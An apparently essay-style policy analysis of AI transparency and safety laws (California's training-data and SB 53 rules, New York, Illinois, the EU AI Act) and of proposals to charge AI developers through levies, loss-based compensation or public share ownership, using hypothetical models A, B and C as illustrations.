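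Bernal used intermediate scrutiny instead. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products, and he rejected the argument that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. But he wanted more evidence on whether the law goes further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free-speech claim, but that was not enough to block the law.

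A food label lists ingredients in order of weight, but OpenAI's summary gives only broad categories. If California accepts summaries this vague, it will be harder to argue that they help consumers, but demanding more detail would strengthen the trade-secret claim. The state could reduce this conflict by publishing what ordinary users need and giving the rest to an auditor.

xAI argued that the law is vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of items is open-ended. Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty. A drafter should still define both terms, because a "data point" could be a token, a page or a whole book.

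The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, and that the court had not published a decision by November 28. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily for xAI, so the decision may not settle xAI's constitutional claims. The law remains in force in the meantime.

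The same court recently let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Facts about a developer's own training data seem closer to the disclosures the court allowed, although the legal issues may differ.

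### How an audit would work

A developer's description of its own data can be wrong even in court. Meta told authors suing it that it had used nine magazine issues from a period of 17 years. A federal judge said that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The authors could challenge Meta's answer because they had lawyers and a judge. An audit duty would provide a similar check without a lawsuit:

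1. Before training, the developer lists every file it will use and computes a hash for each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It gives the hashes to the regulator.
2. After training, the regulator chooses an auditor and the developer pays a fixed fee into a public fund. The developer therefore cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.
3. The auditor compares the total number of tokens on the list with the number in the training logs. If the list has 17 trillion and the logs have 20 trillion, the developer has some explaining to do.
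4. The auditor draws documents at random from the stored training data and checks that each one matches the summary and the searchable record.
5. The auditor compares the crawling logs with old copies of robots.txt files to see whether the crawler respected refusals.
6. The regulator publishes the results, including failures, unlike the inspection scheme for US television stations that reported only passes.

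Random sampling works well for detecting large omissions. If 1% of the documents came from an undisclosed source, a sample of 299 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But a sample is very unlikely to include one particular blog among billions of pages, so creators need the search tool.

The auditor must also check that the developer trained on the files it stored. One method is to rerun part of the training, which Chan and colleagues' data trust would also need. The auditor would work on the developer's premises and take no copies away, to protect the developer's secrets. In the United States, the law should also let a developer challenge an inspection before a neutral decision-maker. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police without giving them that chance.

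### Model A at three depths

The public summary for Model A could look like this. All the details in these samples are invented.

> We trained the model on 20 trillion tokens, counting repeats, using data collected between January 2019 and March 2026. Of these tokens, 60% came from crawled web pages that are not free to reuse, 5% from openly licensed or public-domain material, 15% from material licensed from its owners, and 20% from synthetic text. Three quarters of the synthetic text rephrases crawled pages. The crawlers were ExampleBot, which has obeyed robots.txt since June 2023, and Common Crawl. A file lists the 10,000 web domains that supplied the most text, with the number of tokens from each.

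The searchable record would answer a question about one site:

> Domain: mapleandrye.example. We used 412 pages, or 310,000 tokens, and repeated them once. ExampleBot collected them between March 2021 and August 2024.

The auditor's published report would be short:

> We drew 3,000 documents at random, and 36 (1.2%) were missing from the record. All 36 came from a collection of scanned books that the summary does not mention. We also checked 5,000 visits by ExampleBot since June 2023. In 140 cases (2.8%), it visited pages that robots.txt disallowed. The developer has 60 days to correct both problems.

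These documents would be useful to different people:

| Reader | From the summary | From the record | From the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food blogger who owns the site | The developer was crawling while the blog was online | It took pages in August 2024, although the blog had refused AI crawlers since May | The crawler ignored other refusals too |
| A researcher who studies the commons | 80% of the data is commons-derived on the broad definition, counting rephrased pages, and 5% on the strict one | Whether the answers to a benchmark appear in the training data | The published shares leave out a collection of books |
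| A regulator | Model A passes a 50% threshold on the broad definition | Whether an individual complaint is plausible | Grounds for a correction order or a fine |

The blogger would also learn that the blog's pages supplied only 620,000 of the 20 trillion tokens, counting the repeat, or about three in every hundred million. The 1.2% figure understates the problem of the missing books, because the auditor counted documents and a book is much longer than a typical web page.

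The search tool needs limits. A competitor could look up millions of domains and reconstruct most of the developer's list, and a stalker could search for someone's name. The developer could let anyone check a few domains a day, but require people to prove they own a site before running larger searches. For passage searches, it could require at least 20 consecutive words and return only the number of matches. Researchers who need more could apply under the access rules for vetted researchers.

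A university that already publishes its whole dataset, like the one behind Model B, could satisfy the first two depths with a link to the data and a short description. The law should accept that and reserve compulsory audits for developers above the revenue threshold.

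## Drafting a duty of safety transparency for frontier developers

An audit of a model's training data can show where the text came from, but not whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that require the largest developers to disclose how they handle such dangers, regardless of who wrote the training data.

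### What the law already requires

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and asked a group of experts for recommendations. In September 2025, he signed SB 53, which follows those recommendations. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", because it relies on transparency to make developers act safely and hold them accountable.

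New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and each later one $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

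The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way.

The table compares the four regimes. The state columns follow AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

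| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | The same | The same | Presumed above 10^25; the Commission can add others |
| Revenue that triggers the full duties | Over $500 million | The same | The same | No minimum |
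| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the Commission, with a public summary if managing the risk requires one |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | The framework must cover the use of outside assessors | The same | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions |
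| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| What the developer may withhold from the public | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | The same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

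All three states also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major developer, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

A safety framework is the developer's own description of how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. For example, the developer of Model A might promise not to release a model that gives a biology graduate substantial help in making a dangerous virus. The state laws leave that limit to the developer and let the attorney general fine a large developer that breaks it, so a vague framework carries less legal risk than a strict one. A developer can also relax its framework if it publishes the new version and its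 reasons within 30 days.

In all three states, the theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident under the heading for stolen weights only if it results in death or injury. A developer could have a dangerous model stolen and have nothing to report under that heading until someone was hurt. The EU Code treats such a theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days.

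The fines are small. Model A's developer earns $5 billion a year, so it takes in $1 million in under two hours. The largest European fine for the same company would be about $150 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois bars private lawsuits under its law. New York does the same, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's law.

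Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. The auditor may read the unredacted documents but must not have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the state also has a right only to a redacted report. The audit checks whether the developer complied with its duties, including its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass with a dangerous model.

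### Which models pass the threshold

The threshold of 10^26 operations is easy to calculate but may no longer identify the most capable models. Engineers estimate that a basic training run takes six operations per token for each weight the model uses on that token, about two to make the prediction and four to correct the weights. Model A trained on 20 trillion tokens. If it uses one trillion weights on each, the run takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the state laws apply. If a more efficient design uses 300 billion, the run takes 3.6 × 10^25 and the laws may not apply, even if the model is just as capable. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count towards the total.

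Model B, the university's model, was trained on one trillion tokens. If it has seven billion weights, training it took about 4.2 × 10^22 operations, and reaching the threshold would take about 2,400 times as many.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Kaplan disclosed, and some of them advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counted computing as the statutes do, California's duties to report on each new frontier model and its incidents don't cover the Claude models below 10^26. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, but a law should not depend on voluntary reporting. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The projection may be too high if developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so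 it should cover more models like these Claude models.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that a law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would fit the risk better, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training it. One compromise would be to keep the computing threshold for deciding which companies the law covers, but apply the duties to every general model those companies release.

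### Federal pre-emption and Amodei's proposals

Federal law can override (pre-empt) state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A later White House policy framework called for pre-empting state laws that regulate AI development. The New York and California laws could be prime targets, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

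An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a federal rule that Congress has authorised, or a court judgment. New York is going ahead with its law and has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The state laws already allow federal rules to replace some of their own. California may let developers follow a federal standard for reporting incidents if that standard is at least as strict as the state's. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits. A drafter in another state could copy these provisions, which let a developer file one report instead of several and weaken the complaint that the rules conflict.

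Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants federal legislation that goes well beyond disclosure. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

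The power to block training is the most dangerous provision to draft badly, because an official could use it against a company the president dislikes, as the review of ABC's licences showed. The statute should therefore name the test results that would justify a block and give the developer a quick appeal. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, has a different objection to controls that cover only the largest developers. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he argues that licensing broadcasters ended up protecting the licensees, so standards of behaviour should apply to everyone who offers AI. Amodei's outside evaluators would avoid some of that problem if they worked for the government and published their findings.

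### Laws about risk

The California legislature's findings mention biological attacks, hacking and loss of control, but not the origin of training data. The definition of a foundation model requires a model to be "trained on a broad data set", which could consist of novels a company had commissioned or web pages it had crawled.

The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. A model trained on data the company bought can also cause such an incident.

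The public availability of information even narrows the scope of these laws. A risk is not "catastrophic" if it comes from information that people can find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model. If a chatbot repeats a dangerous recipe from a library book, the recipe itself doesn't count. The laws mainly address what a model adds to public knowledge, not the use of public knowledge to train it, which is the basis of the commons argument.

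Supporters of the laws also base their arguments on risk. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* presents SB 315 as a way to make developers assess catastrophic risks and report incidents.

### What the commons argument could add

Since 1986, US law has given people who live near a chemical plant a right to information about its hazardous chemicals, whether or not they contributed anything to the plant. Their claim is much simpler than one based on having supplied training data. One could argue that people who wrote the training data should have a right to information similar to a shareholder's, but that comparison works only if the public already owns part of the company. Contributors to Wikipedia, for example, gave their work under a licence that requires credit and share-alike terms but not safety reports.

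A right that belonged to contributors might also let them sue to enforce it, which the three state laws don't allow. That could help when an attorney general is unwilling to act. But a legislature could achieve the same thing by letting any resident sue, and then no one would have to establish who contributed.

The limits on public disclosure in California are a reason to require developers to inform the public as well as regulators. The state already makes large developers publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. But incident reports and assessments of risks from models used inside the company go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the public-records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report that anonymizes and combines the incidents.

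Details in these files of how someone broke through a model's safeguards would help the next attacker, whoever wrote the training data. The commons argument seems to favour opening the files, but it has more force where a developer's only reason for secrecy is commercial. If a developer withholds a list of crawled websites as a trade secret, the people who made those websites can reasonably object. They have less claim to a secret method of testing for cyberattacks that the developer's own staff invented.

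There are better reasons for publishing safety information. Outside researchers can find errors a small state office would miss, and customers can compare developers. The California legislature cited accountability, competition and public trust.

If a legislator thinks AI catastrophes are science fiction, an argument based on risk won't persuade them to support SB 53, but one based on fairness might. Fairness would call for different disclosures, though. If the catastrophe is imaginary, a report about it is useless, and the public would gain more from learning where the training data came from or how much traffic chatbots divert from websites.

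Uncertainty about a model's risks is a good reason for disclosure, just as a town that doesn't know whether its bridge is sound should ask for an inspection. That reason applies regardless of whose data the model was trained on.

### Three models and two triggers

A trigger is the fact that brings a developer under a duty. A third hypothetical model, added to A and B, illustrates how a commons trigger would affect a safety law. Model C comes from A's developer and is as large as A, which we assume is above the computing threshold. The developer trained C on licensed scientific journals and on synthetic text that does not rephrase crawled pages. C can give expert help in making a biological weapon.

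| Rule for applying safety duties | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half the data is publicly reachable | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| At least half the data is free to reuse | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Publicly reachable data and size, both required | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
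| Publicly reachable data or size, either enough | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Both commons triggers get the two easy cases wrong. They require a university to write catastrophe reports about Model B, which is small and harmless, and they exempt Model C's developer from reporting what the model can do. The laws in force exclude Model B through their computing and revenue thresholds. New York also exempts academic AI research by accredited universities in the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the scope of the New York and California laws as identical apart from a few such qualifiers.

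Probably no frontier developer avoids public data as completely as Model C's does, but a developer could escape the rule without going that far. Publicly reachable text makes up 65% of Model A's data. If its developer replaced 3.2 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens with licensed or purely synthetic text, the share would fall to 49% and the rule would no longer cover the model, even though it could be exactly as dangerous as before.

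The size test alone gives a better result than a statute that uses both triggers, which a defender of the commons argument might propose. If the statute requires both, C still escapes the duty. If either is enough, B has to produce safety reports that nobody needs.

The two triggers work well together only if they carry different duties. The size test could determine who must test models, report incidents and publish a framework. The commons test, with a minimum revenue, could determine who must publish a training-data summary or search its data for a creator's work. Both sets of duties would then apply to Model A, only the first to C, and neither to B. A legislature could pass such a law, but its safety duties would not depend on the commons argument and would stay the same if a court struck out every reference to public data.

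### Forcing a company to predict disaster

A requirement to publish facts is more likely to survive a challenge in a US court than a requirement to publish opinions about the future. The best recent guide is a Ninth Circuit ruling on two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with over $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires those with over $500 million to report their financial risks from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675 (The Dispute Index (2026), in *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*). The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several Californian business groups sued (Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

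On November 9, 2026, a divided panel of three judges reached different conclusions about different parts of the laws:

| What the company must report | How the court classed it | Result for now |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from its own operations and from the energy it buys (Scopes 1 and 2) | Commercial speech | Reporting goes ahead |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and others it does not control (Scope 3) | Noncommercial speech | Probably unconstitutional |
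| Its financial risks from climate change (SB 261) | Noncommercial speech | Probably unconstitutional, and still blocked |

The court applied intermediate scrutiny to the first group. It reasoned that "emissions disclosures function like product warnings in capital markets", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). It accepted evidence that mandatory reporting had cut such emissions by about 7% to 8%. It did not decide whether the easier *Zauderer* test applied.

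The risk reports faced strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should influence their plans. The court considered these value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject. It also thought the state had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary reports or regulating emissions directly.

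SB 53 requires both kinds of disclosure. A model's release date and test scores are facts about the developer's own product, like Scope 1 emissions. An incident report is mostly factual, although the developer may have to judge whether a deceptive model showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". A public summary of whether a model might help kill more than 50 people is closer to the disclosures SB 261 requires, and people disagree about AI catastrophes almost as strongly as they do about climate policy.

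California would have good answers to a complaint about forced speech. SB 53's disclosures are much closer to product warnings than SB 261's, because they cover how a company's own product might harm other people rather than how outside events might harm the company. SB 53 also lets developers write their own frameworks and doesn't make them agree that a catastrophe is likely. It allows redactions too, which Sokhansanj describes as a safety valve against trade-secret claims, but these do less to answer the forced-speech complaint.

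The state's evidence would be weaker than in the climate case, where regulators can measure a fall in emissions, because nobody can measure a decline in catastrophes that have never happened. California could instead count how many developers began testing for biological risks after SB 53 took effect, or how often outsiders found that a published summary had left out a serious problem. A drafter should plan to collect these figures from the start.

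The climate ruling is also preliminary. The district court still has to decide the merits, and the losing side on each point can seek further review. A Ninth Circuit decision doesn't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. California is also defending its training-data law there against xAI, arguing that transparency to the public is "an important governmental interest" (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). If xAI wins with its broadest arguments, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be open to the same attack, as Sokhansanj warns.

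### Asking for facts instead of forecasts

A drafter can reduce the risk by changing what the developer must write:

| Asks for a judgement | Asks for a fact |
|---|---|
| How likely is the model to contribute to a catastrophe? | Which tests for biological, cyber and control risks did you run, when, and with what scores? |
| Are your safeguards adequate? | How many of 1,000 attempts by outside testers got past the safeguards? |
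| How do you balance safety against progress? | Which results would stop a release, and who approved this one? |

Under the factual version, readers could not tell from a list of scores whether 12 successes in 1,000 attempts is alarming, and a developer could choose easy tests. The statute could name the tests, or let a public body update a list of them. Government scientists could then publish their own assessment based on the results. That assessment would be the state's speech, not the developer's, much like the state-made estimates that the court suggested as an alternative to Scope 3 reports.

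A statute can also regulate what developers do instead of what they write. A duty to test a model before release, keep its weights secure, or admit an evaluator affects speech much less than a duty to publish a forecast. The court similarly suggested that California regulate emissions directly. Most of Amodei's proposals regulate conduct, so they may be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a light-touch law that depends on published opinions. But they would cost developers more and give officials more power.

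### Whether to join the two claims

Some advocates would still put the commons argument into a safety bill to win votes. Illustrators, journalists and forum moderators may not worry much about biological weapons, but many of them resent what AI companies did with their work. Adding them to the people who worry about catastrophes would make the coalition larger. It might also last longer, because public concern about a disaster can fade if years pass without one, while writers who have lost income feel the loss every month.

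SB 53 shows that a safety law can also provide a public benefit. It set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and others access to expensive hardware. The plan is due by January 1, 2027, although that part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it. CalCompute is in a separate section of the law, and no developer's safety duties depend on it. The case for it also doesn't depend on a theory about training data, because lawmakers can decide that public computing is worth paying for.

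There is little evidence that safety laws need these extra allies. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (NBC News, cited in anintent's *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups criticised it (Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*). But OpenAI opposed California's AB 412, which would have made developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. A bill that combined safety rules with copyright disclosure might therefore win illustrators' support but lose the companies'. It would also irritate the White House, which wants developers to use public knowledge freely. However, Illinois is only one state, and Congress may be harder to persuade.

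The combination would also make the law easier to challenge. xAI has already suggested that California's training-data law, which does not mention bias, is about a controversial subject because worries about biased AI partly motivated it. Sokhansanj considers this argument weak, but it would be stronger against a safety law whose preamble said that developers had taken from the public and owed it something.

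A law can survive even if a court rejects one of its stated purposes. In the climate case, the court found too little evidence for California's claim that it was preventing misleading speech, but upheld the emissions reports on the other two grounds. A law is at greater risk when a whole requirement fails. The district court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can survive without Scope 3. If it can't, the emissions reports that were upheld will probably fall too. SB 53 has a clause to keep the rest of the law in force if one part fails. A state duty that looks like payment for copying would also invite the claim that federal copyright law pre-empts it.

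A debt also differs from a safety duty because the developer can pay it off. If Model A's developer bought licences for all its data, or paid a levy that the legislature considered fair, it could argue that it owed the public nothing more, even though the people at risk from the model would be no safer. Legislators who want both should put them in separate bills, or at least separate parts of one bill, each with its own findings and trigger, so that a developer can't offer money in exchange for weaker safety rules.

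## Charging developers: levies, funds and public ownership

Many people who accept the argument from the commons would rather charge developers than impose rules about disclosure or access. In 2026, they proposed taking anything from about 1% of a company's revenue to half of its shares.

### Why paying each contributor fails

The food blog in the audit example supplied 620,000 of Model A's 20 trillion tokens. If A's developer shared out 1% of its $5 billion revenue by token count, the blogger would get $1.55 a year. Even if it shared out all of its revenue this way, the blogger would get only $155.

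To pay that $1.55, the developer would have to find out who owns the blog, whether the owner wrote all of it, and where to send the money. Many contributors used pseudonyms or died long ago. Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that such transaction costs make it impossible to negotiate licences for large training sets.

Registration would shift the work to creators. RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?* describes a proposed new right over machine learning that creators would have to register. The right's designers assumed that many creators, perhaps most, would not bother, because their work has little commercial value as training data. Paying by the token would reward whoever publishes the most text, so a spammer with a language model could earn more than a blogger.

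Anthropic could pay about $3,000 a book in its settlement because books have titles and known owners, and because the claim was for piracy. Forum answers have no titles or known owners, and there is no piracy claim to settle over them. Most current proposals would therefore collect money from developers as a group and distribute it through institutions.

### Three European levies

In March 2026 Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, proposed a levy on the revenue of every company that offers AI models in Europe. In *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, he complained that American and Chinese rivals train under permissive copyright rules or none, while European developers face a patchwork of laws. A central fund would spend the money on new content and on Europe's cultural sectors. In return, developers would get the legal right to train on anything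 freely accessible online, according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content*.

That magazine gives the rate as about 1% to 1.5%. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) cites a reported rate of 1% to 5%, which Mistral had not confirmed. Electron Libre reports that Sacem, which collects royalties for French songwriters, cautiously welcomed the idea, while producers preferred voluntary licences. Mistral has an interest in the plan because it would gain legal certainty and its larger competitors would pay most of the levy.

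The think tank Open Future consulted Mistral, among others, before publishing a more detailed version on November 10. Under Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), any company that commercially supplies access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single fund, wherever it trained the model. Copyright owners would lose the right to opt out of the EU's exception for commercial text and data mining, but would gain a right to payment that they could not sign away.

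The larger part of the fund goes to creators and rightholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share goes to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Research and open-source releases are exempt until someone sells access to the model. Open Future does not set the rate or the shares, or say how to count "deemed model access", which presumably means a company's use of a model inside its own products. The counting method matters because a company that puts a chatbot into its search engine and sells advertising beside it may have no revenue from model access.

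The scheme could harm the commons by encouraging people to restrict access to their work. Content behind a paywall or another access control stays outside the scheme, and its owner can still license it. An illustrator who wants people to see her drawings but doesn't want developers to train on them would have to restrict everyone's access to them.

In a position paper that the news agency dpa reported on November 27, Germany asks the EU to charge AI providers for what their models produce instead of what they train on. Providers would pay when their systems generate text, music or video that competes with human work. The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, had given two reasons for this approach earlier that month, according to KIberblick's *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (2026): EU law governs content generated in the EU wherever the developer trained the model, and authors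 would not have to show that their own work is recognisable in the output.

Collecting societies would pass the money to rightholders who let developers train on their works for free. Rightholders who object would negotiate their own licences. The reports give no rate and no test of when a generated work "competes" with a human one. An advertising text probably does, but it is unclear whether computer code does. KIberblick points out that German collecting societies had promoted payment for output before the government did, and that they would deduct their administrative costs from the payments.

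### Paying only for losses

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, would let developers train on everything and pay only for the harm this does to creators. According to the Rotman School of Management's account of his scheme, creators could claim lost profits, calculated as the difference between what they would have earned had the AI never existed and what they earn now.

*Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises and criticises an October 2026 essay in which Gans set out the case again. Under Gans's proposal, creators could claim only if their losses exceeded a threshold, and they could no longer seek fixed damages for training copies. Suppose a novelist would have earned $60,000 without AI and now earns $45,000. If the threshold is $10,000, the provider owes her the full $15,000. But she has to prove that AI caused the loss, and an expert might charge $20,000 to show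 this.

In Gans's economic model, everyone can see each creator's loss once the AI is on the market, so nobody has to pay to prove it. He concedes that in practice small creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed". Brinsa adds that developers might get permission to train years before creators get a remedy, if creators ever get one. An American court could rule that training is fair use, but only Congress could create the new right to compensation.

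The justification here is copyright's purpose of keeping creators at work, so a developer that causes no loss owes nothing for using a text. A volunteer who wrote a thousand Wikipedia articles could claim nothing, because they have no profits to lose.

### Half of the shares

The bill that Sanders introduced in June rests on a claim to public wealth. It would place a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Fortune (2026). Newsday reports that companies would pay in shares instead of cash, and that any company reaching the threshold later would also owe the tax. Large companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares.

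The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million residents. But the shareholders who own the other half of these companies would receive the same dividend, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, or the fund would have to sell shares to raise the money.

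The threshold also means that a company with $201 million in sales loses half its shares, while one with $199 million loses none. Founders of a company nearing the threshold would have good reason to stop growing, split the company or move abroad. A tax on ownership would probably also face a constitutional challenge, because the US Constitution requires "direct" taxes to be divided among the states by population.

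Public ownership could also change how the government regulates. A government that pays every voter from AI profits loses money when it delays a dangerous model. The commissioners could use their votes to demand more caution, as Sanders intends, but a president who wanted to punish a company for its chatbot's answers would try to appoint commissioners who shared that aim.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) suggests a narrower fund, through which the public would take a share of the gains when "public capital, infrastructure, data and other scarce assets" help to create private value. Where the state supplies land, a grid connection or closed records, this share resembles a condition attached to a grant.

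| Proposal | Ground | Who pays, and on what | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Use of public online content | Companies offering models in Europe, on revenue | A fund for European culture |
| Open Future | Copyright and the upkeep of the commons | Commercial suppliers of model access, on EU revenue from it | Creators, rightholders and institutions that maintain public content |
| Germany | Copyright and competition from generated works | Providers of generative AI, for content generated in the EU | Rightholders who permit training |
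| Gans | Copyright's purpose of keeping creators at work | The AI provider, for proven lost profits | Creators whose losses exceed a threshold |
| Sanders | Public wealth | AI companies with over $200 million in sales, half of their shares | Everyone in America |

### What private-copying levies raised

In 1965 West Germany began charging makers of tape recorders for the copying their customers did at home. Nobody could monitor copying in private homes, so collecting societies took the money from manufacturers and shared it among rightholders. A 2001 EU directive lets member states permit private copying if rightholders receive fair compensation. Most member states fund this compensation with a levy on products such as phones, hard drives and blank discs. In January 2013 António Vitorino, a former EU commissioner who had led a mediation on the levies, put their total at more than €600 million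 a year. According to Liora's *Mistral AI reveals proposed levy funding European cultural creators*, Mistral's proposal draws on this system.

The levies show that a compulsory charge can raise substantial sums without anyone tracing individual copies. But EU law limits what they can be charged on and how the proceeds can be spent. The EU's highest court ruled in 2010 that Spain could not charge for equipment that businesses clearly bought for purposes other than private copying. In 2013 it allowed Austria to give half the proceeds to social and cultural institutions, but only if those institutions benefited the people entitled to compensation. A levy on the same legal basis could therefore fund a songwriters' pension scheme much more easily than Wikipedia's servers.

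### What the Cali Fund raised

The Cali Fund is a closer match for AI. Scientists publish the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes in open databases, and a drug company can use a sequence without depriving anyone else of it. At a UN biodiversity summit in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, governments agreed to ask companies that profit from such data to pay into the fund, and suggested a rate of 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. Half of the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

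A planning document mentioned $1 billion a year for the UN biodiversity fund. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that the fund had received $7,085 by October 20, 2026, after about 20 months. The British companies Prozomix and TierraViva AI had paid $5,000 and $1,000, and the Belgian company E-BIOM had paid $1,085. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026) shows that the fund held $997 at the end of 2025, because the first $1,000 had earned $7 in interest and the office had deducted a $10 fee.

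Contributions to the fund are voluntary. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told AFP that weak and uneven incentives give a company little reason to pay while its rivals don't. According to a policy adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet, no country has or is discussing a law that encourages payment. Companies also worry about paying twice, because a national government might not accept the fund's certificate as proof that they have paid.

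Some companies also reject the fund's premise. A drug-industry federation says that the fund overlaps with existing law and rests on false assumptions about how researchers use the data. Sherrington and Healy (2026) report in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature* that the federation called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. AI developers could easily make the same objection, arguing that their models depend more on engineering than on any web page.

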